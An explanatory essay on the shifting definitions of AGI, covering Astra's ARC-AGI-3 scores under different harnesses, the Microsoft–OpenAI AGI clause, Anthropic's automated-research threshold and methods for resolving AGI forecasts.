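Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems can do together. This distinction matters only for claims about a single model, not for claims about replacement, because a support desk that uses one AI for bills and another for outages needs no more staff than one that uses a single AI for both.

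By some definitions, AGI arrived years ago. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who separates how general a system is from how good it is. He considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman arithmetic. In his view, AGI arrived when machines learned language, and he and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in a 2023 essay.

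Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser that today's systems still fall short. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from much less reading. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Neither complaint is a strong argument against replacement. An employer wouldn't care how much an AI had to read before it could settle a disputed bill, and an AI that can only do its user's work faster is still a good candidate to replace that user.

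### 62.7% or 99.9%

Brockman emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan their moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public and says that people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the foundation ran it with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game).

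The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. The choice of harness affected scores far more than the reasoning setting did. At a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's features.

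The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because a human player doesn't lose her train of thought between moves. With the harness that produced the higher score, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. An employer would also choose whichever setup worked best. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too, and Astra did not meet that requirement.

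According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with the 62.7% Astra scored with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called the model a meaningful step change. But the foundation declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games it uses to test models have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most work. ARC Prize did not change its standard after Astra's success, having said when it launched the games that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

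Later results support its caution. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores on ARC-AGI-3 of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. That month, Fable 5.2 failed every task in a trial Epoch AI based on its own work. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to replace the staff of a small research group.

### A contract that depended on AGI

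Brockman's declaration would have mattered more a year earlier, when OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until it achieved AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who collected the companies' statements about this clause, quotes the version they agreed to in late 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

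These terms gave the two companies opposite financial interests in the definition. If OpenAI's payments were $6 billion a year, for example, each year earlier that the panel declared AGI would save OpenAI $6 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. An independent panel was a sensible way to stop OpenAI from judging its own case, but the panel would still have had to apply a definition to a model like Astra, and billions of dollars would have depended on questions such as which harness to use.

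In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, but on April 27 they published new terms based on dates. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI makes capped payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, concludes that the payments no longer depend on AGI.

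The companies also changed other terms that day, such as making Microsoft's license non-exclusive, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been their main reason. Still, the new arrangement is much harder to dispute because it depends on the end of 2030 rather than on whether AGI has arrived.

### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that automates research. Zinner explains that the policy allows two ways to meet it. The first, which is close to full replacement, requires a model that can do the work of the company's whole research staff, including engineers, without costing much more than they do. The second requires progress to be twice as fast as the baseline, so that one year brings as much improvement as two used to. It must also be plausible that automated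 research causes a substantial part of this speedup, and likely that progress will accelerate further.

Anthropic relied on the pace of progress when it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to replace its staff. Anyone who reads only that the threshold was met could easily conclude that the company no longer needs researchers.

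The policy also lets Anthropic meet the threshold if it can "observe or expect" the doubling, and the company relied on what it expects from future models. This makes sense for a safety warning. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on January 1, but benchmarks take six months to show it. By July, the company has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, with safeguards designed for half as much. Anthropic had reason to worry about such delays. In its original filing on October 26, it warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

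An expectation is much less useful for deciding whether a forecast came true. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted from its assessment, so outsiders can't check the basis for the announcement. Someone who had bet that Anthropic would meet its threshold in 2026 would have won on November 10, even if the doubling never happens.

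METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. On November 6, four days before the announcement, Cotra judged from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

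Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old pace, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Any sharp threshold causes disputes like this when the result is close to it. They are harmless if both sides would take much the same precautions at 1.97 as at 2.

A company can also have reasons to avoid a safety threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also predicted that companies would act on an obvious danger even if no model had technically crossed a threshold.

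Anthropic did not ignore its threshold, which counts somewhat against the first prediction. But admitting that it had met the threshold may not have hurt the company much, since it did so in a document for investors, who may regard faster progress as good news. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development work, looking for dangerous behavior by people and AI systems, and testing its models more thoroughly. Stricter measures appear in the policy only as recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

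### Three ways to resolve a forecast

A forecasting question needs a procedure for deciding whether the event has happened. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a fixed checklist of four conditions for AGI, so forecasts from different years are about the same event. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus's forecasters put AGI 50 years away as recently as 2020. In 2022, a group of superforecasters using the same definition gave a 25% chance by 2048, while by February 2026 Metaculus's forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029. These forecasts came from different groups, but a change in the definition can't explain the shift.

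A checklist fails when AI can meet its conditions without the abilities people care about. 80,000 Hours points out that AI could satisfy Metaculus's list without having a single new scientific insight. AI could also miss the list for years only because of the robotics condition. Checklist writers also can't foresee every detail. If a list had required 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness, Astra would have passed with one harness and failed with another.

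A vote can deal with such surprises because the voters can look at both scores and decide which matters. LEAP's question about AGI resolves when most of its panelists agree that AGI exists, so the forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI's abilities. If AI meets the definition in 2032 but most of the panel accepts this only in 2035, the correct answer is 2035. The panel could also agree too early if enough members voted based on headlines like those of September 2026 instead of the written definition.

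Another LEAP question shows how easily people can misread forecasts of a vote. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is certain that 51% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 51%, and so would one who sees a 51% chance that everyone will choose it and a 49% chance that nobody will. The first is certain that "rapid" will get a majority, while the second sees only a 51% chance of that.

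The institute corrected its report. Its AGI question doesn't have this flaw, since it asks how likely a majority is. But the discussion also revealed a disagreement that better arithmetic can't resolve. Some people thought AI had already achieved the "slow" scenario, while one critic thought the same description amounted to AGI or something close to it. If people disagree that much about how well a description fits today's AI, a vote in 2030 will partly measure how each voter interprets it.

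Cotra prefers to describe the milestone by its consequence, because she thinks phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" lose people's attention and that people interpret them in very different ways. She forecasts that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably keep itself going for centuries, which is a much harder claim to misunderstand. She bets that many people who say we already have AGI would find this forecast absolutely crazy, a disagreement that the term "AGI" obscures.

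However, nobody can run the test. It is easier to check for a consequence that might occur in the ordinary course of business, such as an internet provider running its support desk for a year with no human agents, including contractors. But the provider could do this by no longer helping customers with difficult problems, so the question would also have to require that those problems still get solved.

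### Changing the definition afterward

Anyone who can choose a definition after the event can nearly always claim to have been right. Suppose there are ten definitions of AGI, and AI has a 20% chance of meeting each one by 2030. If these chances are independent, AI has an 89% chance of meeting at least one (1 − 0.8^10), which an enthusiast can then cite to announce success. The probability that it will miss at least one, allowing a skeptic to announce failure, is over 99.9999%. The real chances are far from independent, so the enthusiast's chance is lower than 89%, but both people are still more likely to be able to claim they were right than if they had chosen one definition beforehand.

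The most damaging version of this mistake applies a conclusion about AGI under one definition to AGI under another. Huang says that AGI has arrived, and in Restrepo's model AGI eventually reduces labor's share of income to almost nothing. Together, these claims don't imply that wages are about to collapse, because Restrepo's AGI can do all work, including physical work, and Astra can't.

Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would replace all office workers by 2027, and called this AGI, might now cite Astra's 99.9% as proof that the prediction came true early. But a different and much easier prediction has come true.

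Critics can raise the standard once AI has met it. Musser writes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, such as programs that beat people at chess and Go. Forrester accuses Marcus of something similar. Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI, but after Huang's post he turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

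The charge against Marcus is only partly fair. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on the ten tasks before Astra existed and specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test in response to Astra. But someone who has published two definitions can have the same effect as someone who invents a harder test, by citing whichever definition AI hasn't met.

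Raising the threshold is sometimes reasonable. If an AI passes a law exam but can't do a lawyer's job, the exam was a poor measure of the ability to practice law, and people who care about lawyers' jobs should replace it. They should also concede that anyone who forecast the exam result was right, and use the new test in a new forecast.

Companies have more reason to loosen their definition of AGI when they want to announce success. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is much stricter than most people's threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans or at what. Brockman did not claim that Astra meets the charter's definition, but readers who know that definition could assume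 he meant it.

### Vagueness near the goal

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognize, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says a goal like AGI can become vaguer as people approach it without having been meaningless.

People need to agree on an exact definition of AGI only when AI is close to the threshold, because a system may then meet one plausible definition and still fall short of another. In 2020, everyone could agree without an exact definition that a pocket calculator was not AGI and that a machine able to do all human work would be.

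Definitions matter more now that AGI is forecast to arrive sooner. When Metaculus's forecasters put AGI 50 years away, a ten-year gap between the dates forecast under two definitions was a fifth of the wait, and most people could ignore it. In February 2026 their median forecast was 2033, about seven years away, so a ten-year gap would be longer than the wait itself.

But the comparison assumes that all the definitions lie in roughly the same place, and some never did. AI researchers' forecasts for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, even when both still seemed distant. Agüera y Arcas looks at how many kinds of thing a machine can do at all, while Nilsson looked at paid jobs, and progress toward one need not bring the other much closer. People who talk about AGI may be like travelers who all said they were going "north" but meant Lyon, Paris or Oslo. Irving is right that vagueness near the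 goal doesn't make the goal meaningless, but that doesn't show that everyone had the same goal.

### Dropping the word and fixing the dates

The case for dropping the term "AGI" is that it is no longer very informative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Cotra tries to avoid it because today's models are fairly general and fairly intelligent, so the term "practically begs to be watered down". When the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, Cotra disagreed, noting that the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine, though she didn't find the disagreement very interesting.

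A new name wouldn't stay precise for long if companies could profit from claiming it. "Powerful AI" and "superintelligence" can lose their meaning in the same way. Forecasters don't need any of these names, because a good question fully describes the event. They can replace "AGI by 2050" with "by 2050, AI on sale to the public beats most professionals at nearly all desk work", followed by the exact percentages, without losing any meaning.

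Several such descriptions, each with a date, would settle more than a single one would. Suppose one person gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 10%. They then give probabilities for four events that are more specific.

| Event | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, AI answers 99% of queries at a large internet provider without human help | 90% | 85% |
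| By the end of 2029, call center employment worldwide is at least 25% below its 2023 peak | 80% | 15% |
| By the end of 2030, a large provider has run its support desk for a year without any human agents | 70% | 60% |
| By the end of 2035, call center employment worldwide is at least 90% below its 2023 peak | 60% | 5% |

They agree fairly well about what AI will be able to do at one company, but they disagree about how quickly AI will spread, which the question about AGI had hidden.

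The 2029 event is the most useful of the four for judging between the two forecasters, because it comes early and their forecasts for it are far apart. Suppose an observer considers them equally credible. If employment falls by at least 25%, the observer should give the first forecaster's view a probability of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.15) = 84%. If it doesn't, the probability of the second forecaster's view rises to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.20) = 81%. The result for 2028 would hardly change the observer's mind, since both forecasters expect the same outcome.

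A few forecasts about AI can already be tested against a deadline. Marcus and Brundage's bet concerns the end of 2027. In November 2025, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's conditions for Anthropic's "powerful AI", with a deadline of July 2027. As far as Greenblatt knew at the time, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official forecast for AGI, so the other companies had made no official prediction that an outsider could test.

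Thresholds fixed in advance still need a judge for close cases and a description of the test conditions, including the software around the model. They can also lose their value once companies start training models to pass them. Some test tasks should therefore stay secret until the deadline, or the threshold should be something hard to fake, such as running a support desk without staff for a year.

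Johnson asks why definitions like OpenAI's should judge general intelligence by what the labor market pays for, when care, responsibility and democratic reasoning also matter. No set of thresholds can answer this objection, because two people could agree about every event in the table and still disagree about what should count as general intelligence.
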